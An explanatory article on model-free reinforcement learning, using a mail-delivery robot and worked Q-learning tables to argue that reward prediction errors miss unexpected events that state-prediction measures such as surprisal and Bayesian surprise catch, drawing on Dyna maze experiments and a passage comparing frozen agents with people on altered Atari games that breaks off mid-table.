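# Model-free reinforcement learning and the detection of unexpected events

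## What does Q-learning learn, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or the controller of a robot) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its methods are either model-based or model-free. A model-based method chooses actions using a model of the environment, learned or given, that predicts what follows from each action. A model-free method learns from experience, without such a model, how much reward each action tends to bring, or simply which actions to favour. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins presented in his 1989 doctoral thesis, is the standard example of a model-free method and is simple enough to work through on paper.

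One argument is that this simplicity has a drawback, because an agent that never predicts what will happen next cannot notice that something very strange has just happened. Whether this is right depends on what the agent stores and what it discards.

Watkins started from much the same question. In *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls learning from a 1962 textbook how to calculate the best behaviour in a world whose rules are fully known. He then imagined a small animal living in such a world without knowing the rules. It would see one situation at a time, act, collect a reward and move to another situation. He wondered whether it could learn to behave optimally and how much it would need to remember. With Q-learning, it needs to remember one number for each action in each situation.

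### States, rewards and Q-values

Such a world is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

For example, a robot might carry post from a mail room to an office. The mail room's east door leads to a corridor, and its west door leads to a courtyard. From either place, the move "go on" takes the robot to the office, where it receives a reward of 10 and the run ends. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

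The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. If $R_{t+1}, R_{t+2}, \dots$ are the rewards after time $t$, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the delivery is worth 10 to a robot standing in the corridor and 9 to a robot still in the mail room.

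The Q-value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the example, the correct Q-values are 9 for each door and 10 for "go on" from either the corridor or the courtyard. An agent needs only these values to behave well, since it can look up its current state and take the action with the highest value. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, stress that agents can learn them from experience alone, without having to "build maps of the domains".

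### The update

The robot begins with a table of Q-values, all zero, and corrects one entry after every step. Suppose it took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The last term in the bracket is the agent's old estimate of the action's value. The other terms give the new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. The rule takes that state's value to be the largest Q-value available there. The difference between the new and old estimates is the reward prediction error, also called the temporal-difference error. It is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is added to the old estimate.

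With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, three runs through the east door go as follows. (The office ends the run, so its own value counts as 0.)

| Run | Step | Reward prediction error | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leave by east door | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | go on from corridor | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | leave by east door | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | go on from corridor | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
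| 3 | leave by east door | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | go on from corridor | 10 + 0 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run the robot learns nothing about the door, because the corridor's entry is still zero when it passes through. On the second run the effect of the reward moves back one step, to the door. Over further runs the two entries approach 9 and 10, and the errors shrink towards zero.

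A robot that always took the action with the highest value would now use only the east door. The west door's value would stay at zero, because only a trip through that door could correct it. *Tutorial 2*, a teaching notebook by Castro from Neuromatch Academy, gives the usual remedy, the epsilon-greedy rule. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the agent picks an action at random instead of consulting its table. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robot would try the west door on about one run in twenty, which in time would bring that entry close to 9 as well. Watkins calls reinforcement learning only half an algorithm, with the control of exploration as the other half.

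Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace (the successive rates for each entry sum to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum). The proof also assumes that the probabilities of transitions and rewards stay fixed.

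### What the table does not keep

The reward is a single number, however many things the designer cares about. If the robot should also avoid bumping into people and save its battery, the designer subtracts something for each bump and each unit of charge used, and the robot receives the total. A delivery may earn 8 instead of 10 because of a bump or because of battery use, and the reward does not indicate which.

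Real systems use the same design. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid robots to walk using a reward that adds up fewer than ten terms, while many earlier designs had more than twenty. Some terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and staying on its feet, and others penalise a leaning torso or jerky movements. The learning rule receives the sum of the terms, however many there are.

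The next state also enters the update as one number. The agent observes $s'$ in full, which Watkins and Dayan list as a separate step of the algorithm, but the update uses only its value, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Suppose that after long training the robot leaves by the east door and finds itself in the courtyard, which has never happened before and should be impossible. The reward prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, the same as it would have been in the corridor, so the table doesn't change. The robot then looks up the courtyard in the table, finds that "go on" is worth 10, and delivers the post. It acts correctly for the state it is in, but nothing in its calculations reflects how unexpected that state was.

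If the courtyard had been worth less than the corridor, the error would have been negative and the entry for the east door would have dropped. The table would still store only a lower number, not which state had followed.

### The same experience, stored as a model

A model-based learner can walk through the same building and keep something else. In the simplest version it counts. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that led to $s'$, its estimate of the transition probability is

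$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

Suppose the robot has left by the east door 100 times and reached the corridor every time. To avoid zero probabilities, the learner adds one imaginary visit to the count for each of the four places, which gives the corridor a probability of 101/104 and the courtyard 1/104. If the door then opens onto the courtyard, the learner had given that outcome a probability of about 1%, and the usual measures of surprise are calculated from such probabilities. The counts keep a record of the unexpected transition afterwards.

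That figure cannot be calculated from the Q-table. In a second building, the east door might lead to the corridor or the courtyard with equal probability. The correct Q-values would be the same as in the first building, 9 for each door and 10 for each "go on", so no calculation on the table can show whether arriving in the courtyard was unexpected or routine. An agent with a model can also work out the effects of changes it has not experienced. If someone reports that the courtyard is now a dead end, a model-based robot can change that one fact and work out that the west door has lost its value, whereas a Q-learner has to learn this through experience.

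Q-learning's main advantage over learning a model is that it needs less computation to choose an action. A learner with a good model of transitions and rewards, and time to plan, can compute the Q-values for itself. The Q-learner can look them up without planning, and they don't depend on a model being right. This can matter a good deal early in learning, and Watkins and Dayan warn against acting at that stage as though a half-learned model were accurate.

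Current definitions agree that model-based systems have an explicit model of the environment and model-free systems do not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the transition and reward functions as part of the environment and inaccessible to the agent. A model-free agent learns the best actions directly from interaction, while a model-based agent also learns an approximation of those functions. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) add that the designers of a model-based system decide where the model is located, so no one has to search for it. Model-free systems have no explicit model, although researchers have reported some that seem to develop map-like representations on their own.

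Watkins and Dayan describe a continuum between model-free and model-based learning, so the distinction is less sharp than the example of the two robots suggests. An agent can save its past steps and run them through the update again. In the limit of endless replay, it arrives at the same Q-values as a planner using a model estimated from those steps. Many modern Q-learners store past steps, including the next states, so their memory contains the evidence that the east door has always led to the corridor. But the algorithm uses this evidence only to compute more reward prediction errors, and never compares today's transition with the stored ones.

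### Neural networks and policy gradients

A table needs an entry for every action in every state, which is impractical when the state is a camera image or the angles of thirty joints. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the output moves towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The error signal is the same as for the table, but a correction for one state also shifts the values of similar states. The network therefore produces a value even for a state the agent has never met, and nothing in that value shows that the state is new. Without a table, Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge, as Watkins had already shown in his thesis.

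Other model-free methods adjust the policy itself, meaning the probability of each action in each state. These are the policy-gradient methods. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the central formula, in which $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $J$ for the expected return:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

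Training shifts probability towards actions in proportion to the return they bring. The true $Q$ is unknown, so each method has to estimate it. REINFORCE, the simplest method, uses the return that actually followed. In its plain form it does not predict anything, not even reward. Actor-critic methods also learn $V(s)$, the expected return from a state, and subtract it from the estimate of $Q$, so that only results better than expected make an action more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. None of these methods predicts which state will come next.

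### Where model-free training is used now

Much of the recent progress in walking robots has come from model-free training. The main model-based alternative, model predictive control, continually re-plans the robot's movements using a model of its dynamics, and *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) credits it with remarkable performance. *Mind Your Steps* (2026) cites the difficulty of modelling terrain as one reason research has shifted towards model-free learning. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), training entirely in simulation is now a common way to produce controllers for walking and for getting up after a fall. PPO has been the de facto standard algorithm for this work. Seo and colleagues returned to methods that learn Q-values and, using one graphics card, trained humanoids in 15 minutes to walk on rough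 ground and under repeated shoves.

The simulator is a model of the world that engineers maintain, but the policy never uses it to predict anything. When a robot on real ground meets something the simulator lacked, people find the mismatch, correct the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues describe this cycle as the ordinary course of development. For their real robots, they used saved checkpoints, copies of the policy from a chosen moment in training. A policy that runs without further learning does not even compute a reward prediction error.

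Language models are the other major use of model-free reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models is model-free, mostly using PPO and a related algorithm called GRPO. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the reward is usually zero until the whole answer is scored at the end. GRPO doesn't use a learned value estimate, as *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) explains, and instead takes its baseline from the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. If two of four answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the baseline is 0.5, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely.

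In this formulation, the next state is the old text plus one token, so it is never unexpected, and the score is the only information from outside. This changes once a model calls tools or browses the web, because the replies come from outside and can be unexpected. Yang and colleagues add the caveat that a language model has already learned to predict text before any reinforcement learning begins, so it may serve as an implicit model of its environment.

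### The claim

An agent notices an unexpected event, in the sense used here, only if it computes some quantity that comes out differently because the event was unexpected. This requires an earlier prediction that the event contradicts. The counting robot had predictions about places, while the Q-learning robot had predictions about reward, which the courtyard happened to match. The claim to examine is therefore that if an agent doesn't predict events, an event can contradict only its expected reward.

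## Which unexpected events can a reward prediction error register?

Identifying which unexpected events a reward prediction error misses requires a separate measure of how unexpected each event was. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise from neuroscience and psychology. All of them assume an agent with expectations about its next observation, but they differ in what they calculate once the observation arrives.

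### Measures of surprise

A widely used measure is surprisal, also called Shannon surprise. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what then happened:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\ln p(s' \mid s,a)$$

An outcome the agent was certain of has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. In nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, an outcome with an even chance has a surprisal of 0.69, a one-in-a-hundred outcome 4.6 and a one-in-a-million outcome 13.8.

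The state prediction error uses the same probability and equals $1 - p(s' \mid s,a)$. *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) introduced it as the error signal a model-based learner uses to correct its transition probabilities. It ranks events in the same order as surprisal, but it approaches 1 as events become rarer, so very rare events get similar scores. A one-in-a-hundred outcome scores 0.99 and a one-in-a-million outcome scores 0.999999.

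Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. For this the agent needs more than a single estimate of each probability. It needs a belief $\pi$ that spreads its confidence over all the values $\theta$ that the probabilities might have. An observation turns the old belief $\pi_t$ into a new one, $\pi_{t+1}$, and the Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

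$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}] = \int \pi_t(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\pi_t(\theta)}{\pi_{t+1}(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Suppose that, in the mail robot's building, a counting model has recorded 98 trips through the east door, all leading to the corridor (room B) and none to the courtyard (room C). The model adds one imaginary visit to each room's count, so it gives room C a probability of 1/100. If the door now leads to room C, the surprisal is 4.6 nats, the state prediction error is 0.99 and the Bayesian surprise is 0.57 nats. If it leads to room B again, the figures are 0.01 nats, 0.01 and 0.00005 nats.

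An event can also have high surprisal but low Bayesian surprise. Every roll of a fair hundred-sided die has a probability of 0.01, so its surprisal is 4.6 nats, the same as room C's, although nobody would find a roll of 37 strange. An agent that has watched 9,900 rolls, 99 for each face, learns very little from the next one, so its Bayesian surprise is only about 0.005 nats. High surprisal therefore doesn't always mean that something odd has happened, and an agent also has to consider how much surprisal the situation normally produces.

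Modirshanechi and colleagues sort the definitions into four categories by what they quantify. Surprisal and the state prediction error are types of prediction surprise, which measures how badly a prediction failed. Bayesian surprise is a type of information-gain surprise. Confidence-corrected surprise gives a mistake a higher score when the agent was more confident. Change-point detection surprise measures how strongly an observation suggests that the environment has changed, and its main example, the Bayes factor surprise, is mostly useful for deciding how an agent should respond.

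The absolute value of the reward prediction error also counts as prediction surprise in this scheme, since it measures the difference between a predicted number and the one received. In *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues (2023) call it a secondary surprise signal because it is based on a one-number summary of the observation instead of the observation itself.

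### Surprise is not novelty

An event can be novel without being surprising, although people often use the two words interchangeably. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *Novelty is not surprise* with a missing refrigerator. Someone who comes home to find the fridge gone, because a room-mate has sent it off for repair, is surprised. If the room-mate had mentioned the repair beforehand, the kitchen without its fridge would still be novel, but not surprising.

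Familiar things can also be surprising. The 2023 review by Modirshanechi and colleagues describes a sequence of pictures in which a red square and a red circle alternate. A red circle that appears where a square was expected is surprising, even though the viewer has seen many red circles. If the sequence then switches to alternating blue squares and blue triangles, the second blue triangle is expected but unfamiliar.

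For novelty, Xu and colleagues use a formula that resembles surprisal:

$$\text{novelty}(s) = -\ln \frac{C(s)+1}{t+N}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the number of times the agent has met state $s$, $t$ is the total number of observations and $N$ is the number of states. Unlike surprise, novelty does not depend on the previous state or the action. Their experiment had 11 states, so after 989 observations, a state the agent had met 99 times would have a novelty of 2.3 nats and a state it had never met would have a novelty of 6.9 nats. In their model, after a sudden change in the environment, a transition that used to be expected can quickly become surprising, but a state the agent has met many times takes a long time to become novel again.

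The distinction matters for the mail robot, which has often entered room C through the west door. Its arrival there through the east door is surprising but not novel, so a detector that only counted visits to rooms would miss it. Surprise and novelty may also have different uses. *Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected* (Modirshanechi, 2024) describes a model of human behaviour in which surprise sets the speed of learning and novelty drives exploration.

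### A missed event and a false alarm

As before, leaving by the east door is worth 9 and rooms B and C are both worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unexpected arrival in room C therefore gives a reward prediction error of 0, although its surprisal is about 4.6 nats. The error would be 0 no matter how improbable room C had been.

A reward prediction error cannot register unexpected events when there are no rewards. Gerstner's lecture *The role of exploration, novelty, and surprise in RL* gives the series 3 9 7 3 9 7 3 9 7, which continues in the same way until a 4 replaces a 7. Readers notice the 4 although they gain and lose nothing by it. Gläscher and colleagues ran an experimental session without rewards, in which participants spent 80 trials moving through a small tree of images by pressing the buttons they were told to press. After each first choice, one image followed with probability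 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Once a learner knows these probabilities, its state prediction error is 0.3 after the common image and 0.7 after the rare one. A model-free learner's reward prediction error is zero on all 80 trials.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. Suppose the robot can press a button on a machine that pays either 0 or 20 with equal probability, and that the run then ends. The correct Q-value is 10. Once the robot has learned it, every press gives an error of +10 or −10, even though the machine is working as it always has. If the machine then pays 10 for the first time, the error is 10 − 10 = 0. A counting model that allowed for payments of 0, 10 and 20, and was fitted to 98 presses, 49 paying 0 and 49 paying 20, would give the payment of 10 a probability of 1/101.

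| Event | Reward prediction error | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| East door leads to room B, as usual | 0 | 0.01 |
| East door leads to room C | 0 | 4.6 |
| Machine pays 20, as it often does | +10 | 0.7 |
| Machine pays 0, as it often does | −10 | 0.7 |
| Machine pays 10 for the first time | 0 | 4.6 |

An alarm triggered by large errors would go off at every ordinary payment and miss both strange events. The robot could reduce the false alarms by tracking how much its errors usually vary at each machine or door, so that an error of 10 would count as normal here. But the alarm would still miss the strange events, because an error of 0 is small on any scale.

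### A state the agent has never seen

When the robot enters a completely new state, the error depends on the Q-values the designer gave that state at the start. Suppose the east door opens onto room D, which the robot has never entered. The error is $0.9v - 9$, where $v$ is the highest starting Q-value for room D. If $v$ is 0, the error is −9. If $v$ is 10, the error is 0, and if $v$ is 20, it is +9.

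Designers choose starting values for reasons other than detection, and their choices differ. The mail robot's table began at 0. Gerstner discusses starting every action at 10, a method called optimistic initialization that encourages an agent to try untried actions. In *Metacontrol of decision-making strategies in human aging*, the model-free learner starts every action at 4.5, halfway between the smallest and largest possible rewards. Each trial in that study has two stages, and the error at the first stage is the value of the second-stage state minus the value of the action that led to it. On the first trial, this error is 4.5 − 4.5 = 0, whichever state appears.

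Even when a new state produces a large error, the error does not indicate that the state is new. The robot would get the same error of −9, and make the same update, on entering a familiar room that it knew to be worthless. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the east door would fall from 9 to 4.5, even if room D later turned out to be a short cut to the office.

With a neural network in place of the table, the error depends on which known rooms the network treats as similar to room D. If room D looks much like room B, the network will probably value it at about 10 and the error will be close to zero.

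### Many events, one error

These examples have a common cause. Once the agent has chosen action $a$ in state $s$, the error depends on what happens next only through the quantity

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Every combination of reward and next state that gives the same $y$ gives the same error, so no later calculation on the error alone can recover which combination occurred.

A detector whose only input is the error therefore cannot distinguish the robot's arrival in room C from its arrival in room B, because the input is 0 both times. If it goes off in room C, it must also go off in room B, which would raise a false alarm on 99 trips out of 100. Adding chance doesn't help, because a detector that goes off at random for 5% of zero errors will catch only 5% of the arrivals in room C and will raise a false alarm at 5% of the arrivals in room B. Waiting for further errors doesn't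 help either, since "go on" leads to the office from either room and gives an error of 0 again. The argument does not apply to a detector that also reads the state, but it would need some way of working out which states to expect.

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove a related result. They treat an observation as a pair made up of the next state and the "extended reward", which is the reward plus the discounted value of that state. The absolute error in predicting the pair is then the error for the state plus the error for the extended reward. The unsigned reward prediction error is the error for the extended reward alone. In the robot example, if room B is written as (1, 0) and room C as (0, 1), the model's average prediction is (0.99, 0.01). An arrival in room C is off by 0.99 in each position, so the state error is 1.98. The error for the extended reward is 0, so the reward prediction error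 does not register the arrival.

A reward prediction error sometimes loses no information about what was unexpected. In a simple bandit task, an agent chooses between options and observes only the reward, so there is no next state to mispredict and the reward prediction error is the full prediction error. In tasks with next states, it still ranks events correctly if all the possible next states are equally surprising.

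Researchers sometimes use the many-to-one mapping on purpose. In *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, participants saw cues that predicted sweet or salty food, which appeared on the left or the right. The reward model coded every delivery as 1, so a sweet snack on the left and a salty one on the right produced the same error if their cues had the same value. Tracking what participants learned about flavour and side required a second model, driven by state prediction errors.

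If every room had a slightly different value, an exact reading of the error could show which room the robot had entered, but not how improbable that room was. Suppose room C is worth 9.9 instead of 10. The error on arriving there is then about −0.09, which differs from the error for room B only because room C is worth less. An alarm set to go off at −0.09 would also go off whenever a delivery earned slightly less than usual because of a bump or extra battery use. To interpret the small error correctly, the detector would need information about which rooms usually follow the east door, which the Q-table lacks.

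### Does the agent need to notice?

The reward prediction error registers many unexpected events because it responds whenever an event changes the reward or leads to a state whose learned value differs from what the agent expected. If the east door led to a storeroom that the robot had learned to value at 2, the error would be 0.9 × 2 − 9 = −7.2, and it would occur when the robot arrived, before it missed a delivery.

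Everyday surprises often involve both reward prediction errors and state prediction errors. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* gives a free doughnut with a morning coffee as an example of the first and a coffee shop closed for maintenance as an example of the second. But the closed shop should also produce a negative reward prediction error, because it would disappoint a customer who wanted coffee.

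A run of large reward errors may even be a sign that the situation itself has changed. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes a theory of this kind about extinction, the procedure in which a cue stops being followed by its usual outcome. Animals stop responding to the cue, but the response can return after some time has passed or in different surroundings. According to the theory, the large errors at the start of extinction lead the animal to infer that it is in a new state, so it learns something new about that state and keeps the old association. Experimenters tested this by still presenting the outcome now and then during extinction, which made the errors smaller. The response then returned less strongly, as the theory predicts. A large reward error may therefore work as a signal of change, but a change gradual enough to keep the errors small would not set it off. (It is also possible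 that the errors in the brain are richer than those of Q-learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports a continuing debate over whether dopamine signals carry information about states as well as value.)

A defender of model-free learning can go further and argue that the missed events don't matter. The agent's only aim is reward, so it can ignore anything that never affects reward. If rooms B and C are equally good ways to reach the office, treating them alike doesn't reduce the robot's reward. A robot that stopped to investigate every improbable pattern of leaves in the courtyard would deliver less post. On this view, having many events lead to the same error is an advantage, because the agent ignores differences that are irrelevant to its task.

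This is a good argument about events that never affect reward, but some events affect reward only later, and the error at the time can be zero for these too. The value of 10 for room C summarizes past trips. If the door led there because builders have begun to move the walls, past trips may be a poor guide to what comes next, and the improbable arrival could be the first evidence of this.

Suppose one of the robot's wheels starts to rattle. The robot's sensors pick up the rattle, so it is part of the state, but the reward stays the same. Twenty steps later, the wheel comes off on the step when the robot would have earned a reward of 10 for a delivery. Suppose also that the Q-values for the rattling states start out equal to those for the same places without a rattle. The error is then zero from the start of the rattle until the wheel comes off, when it is −10.

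With the basic update, the effect of that loss moves back only about one step each time the same sequence happens, as the effect of the first delivery did in the mail room. The wheel would have to come off about twenty times before the start of a rattle produced any error. Eligibility traces, which Gerstner's lecture also covers, can speed this up. They keep a fading record of recent states and actions, so one error can correct many entries at once, but they still can't help until a wheel has come off for the first time. Even with fully correct values, the error at the start of the rattle would be small, because a loss of 10 twenty steps ahead counts for $10 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 1.2.

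A world model that gave the rattle a probability of one in a thousand would register a surprisal of 6.9 nats the first time it happened. This signal would be available twenty steps before the wheel came off, while the robot could still stop, although it would not identify the wheel as the problem or predict that it would come off.

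## What does a model-free agent do when its world changes?

An agent has only one chance to register a single odd event, but it encounters a lasting change, such as a permanently closed corridor, on every trip. If it misses the change the first time, it may still adapt later, provided it is still learning.

A learning agent corrects its values after every step. Many agents in practical use are frozen, like the saved checkpoints on the humanoid robots. Their weights no longer change, and they compute no reward prediction error. If the path a frozen agent usually takes stops leading to reward but looks the same as before, the agent will keep taking it for as long as it runs.

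### The delay before a learning agent switches

Suppose a learning agent chooses between two paths. One has always paid 10 and the other 6, and the agent's Q-values match. Then the better path starts to pay 0. Each visit moves its Q-value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards 0, so after $n$ visits the value is

$$Q_n = 10\,(1-\alpha)^n$$

The agent switches paths once its value estimate for the current path falls below 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.90, so the agent switches after 5 visits. With a learning rate of 0.01, it switches after 51. The delay is longer when the other path is worse. If that path's reward were only 1, switching would take 22 visits at the higher rate and 230 at the lower one.

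A high learning rate shortens the delay but makes the agent overreact to chance. At a rate of 0.5, the agent would leave the dead path after one visit. A single payment of 0 would also make it abandon the machine that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability, because the machine's Q-value would fall from 10 to 5.

The falling learning rates that guarantee convergence in a fixed world work badly in a changing one. A standard choice is a rate of $1/k$ on the $k$-th visit, which makes the Q-value the average of all rewards received on that path. After 1,000 visits with a reward of 10, it takes another 667 visits with a reward of 0 to bring that average below 6.

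At a rate of 0.1, the five visits to the dead path produce errors of −10, −9, −8.1, −7.29 and −6.56. The agent registers the loss, and the loss changes its behaviour. But an unlucky press on a machine that is working normally also gives an error of −10, and the agent responds to both in the same way. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that Q-learning has no mechanism for monitoring changes, so an agent that uses it cannot infer that its environment has changed. It simply overwrites its old policy. This is wasteful when old conditions return, as they do at a road junction that alternates between rush hour and quiet periods. (Their own method adds a change detector to Q-learning.)

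### Why the news travels one state per visit

The figure of 5 visits assumes that the payment comes right after the choice. Usually several steps separate them, and the agent takes much longer to adjust. As in the mail room, the correction moves back only one state per visit, because the agent corrects each state's value only after using the old value to update the state before it.

Suppose the path that used to give a reward of 10 is five moves long and has no branches, and the agent chooses between the two paths at a fork just before the first move. For simplicity, there is no discounting, so every move on the path starts with a Q-value of 10. The learning rate is 0.1. After the reward stops, the Q-values change as follows.

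| Runs since the change | Fifth move | Fourth | Third | Second | First (at the fork) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 9.90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9.72 | 9.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 9.19 | 9.91 | 9.995 | 9.9999 |
| 42 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.95 | 3.84 | 5.88 |

For the first four runs, the error at the fork is exactly 0. The agent walks to the empty end of the path 42 times before it prefers the alternative worth 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the switch would take a little over 400 runs. Eligibility traces and replayed experience both reduce this delay.

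A physical obstacle can give an even weaker signal than a missing payment. Suppose builders put a barrier in the corridor between the mail robot and the office. The robot tries to go on, stays where it is and receives no reward. The corridor's value in the table is still 10, so the error is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of "go on" drops from 10 to 9.9. Turning back to the mail room is worth 8.1, so unless the robot explores, it will push against the barrier 21 times before turning back has the higher value. In a counting model, if this move had led to the office on every earlier trip, the first failed attempt would produce a state prediction error close to 1.

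### Improvements are harder to find than losses

A drop in reward on the agent's usual route eventually produces prediction errors, but an increase on a route it isn't taking produces none. Suppose the agent has switched to the path with a reward of 6, and the reward on the old path then returns to 10. The agent still receives the 6 it expects on every run, so every error is 0.

Random exploration can still lead the agent back to the old path. If the reward comes right after the choice and the agent picks at random on 10% of runs, it will try the old path about once in 20 runs. One such visit raises the old path's estimated value from 5.90 to 6.31, which is enough for the agent to switch back.

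This works much less well when the improvement lies several moves off the usual route. Suppose there are four actions in each state and the agent explores 10% of the time. The probability of one particular exploratory move is 0.1 × 1/4, or 0.025, and the probability of five in a row is $0.025^5$, or about one in 100 million. An agent that passed the right starting point once a second would take about three years on average to make all five moves.

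An agent has to explore beyond its usual route to discover a change elsewhere. A better error signal wouldn't solve this problem, because the usual route still behaves as it always did, and even an agent that remembered perfectly which state follows which would find nothing surprising there.

### Two mazes that changed

Two experiments from 1990 tested what a learned model adds to Q-learning and what makes an agent explore again. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, a family of agents that learn a world model alongside their values. After each real step, Dyna-Q makes the usual Q-learning update and records in its model which state and reward followed. It then makes more updates using imagined steps drawn from the model, ten for each real step in the two experiments. These updates spread changes in value back along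 a path without the agent having to walk it again. In an unchanging maze of 6 by 9 squares, a Dyna agent with 100 imagined steps per real step had generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, each trip added only one step to the route the agent had learned.

Dyna-Q+ also gives the agent a reason to recheck old knowledge. It adds a bonus to the reward for each action, so that the update uses

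$$r + c\sqrt{n}$$

in place of $r$. Here $n$ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and $c$ is a small constant. The bonus is $10c$ after 100 steps and $100c$ after 10,000. Planning passes it back from state to state like any other reward, so a long-untried action can draw the agent towards it from several moves away. The agent no longer depends on making five random moves in a row.

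In the blocking maze, a short path led to the goal for the first 1,000 steps. Sutton then closed it and opened a longer path on the other side of the barrier. Over 50 runs, Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. A third agent, Dyna-AHC, kept its policy separate from its value estimates, as actor-critic methods do. It also had a model, but it earned almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the change.

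Dyna-Q succeeded here because its model was too optimistic. The model still showed the closed passage as open, so planning sent the agent there, where it ran into the barrier and corrected the model.

In the shortcut maze, the agents had only a long path for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter path and left the long one open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Dyna-Q's model still had the shortcut blocked, and every simulated step came from that model, so further planning only strengthened the agent's preference for the long path. The state in these mazes is just the agent's current square, so the agent also couldn't see the opening from a distance.

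An agent that has a model but no reason to recheck it therefore misses the shortcut, just as an agent with a Q-table does. Dyna-Q+ doesn't detect the change when it happens, since its bonus grows with elapsed time whether or not anything has changed. Because it keeps rechecking, Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less reward than Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expects it to do worse in the long run in a world that never changes. He suggests learning a value of $c$ that suits how changeable the world is.

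A model-free agent could keep the same count of steps for each action, because counting doesn't require predicting the next state. But without imagined steps, the bonus would spread back only one state per visit. All three of Sutton's agents in the changing mazes had a model, so the experiments don't measure how much longer a plain Q-learner would have taken.

### Frozen agents on altered Atari games

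In the mazes, the agents could still learn after the change. An agent whose weights are frozen can respond only if the change alters its inputs, and its response then depends on how its network handles inputs that were absent from its training.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this with HackAtari, which creates variations of Atari games by overwriting parts of their memory while they run. They took agents trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and ran them on the variations without further training. Most variations were meant to make the game easier or change only its appearance, since a low score on a harder game might reflect the added difficulty. About 130 people also took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a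 variation for another 15.

The table compares these people with DQN, the best-known deep version of Q-learning.

| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 | −15 | −15.2 | −12.2 |
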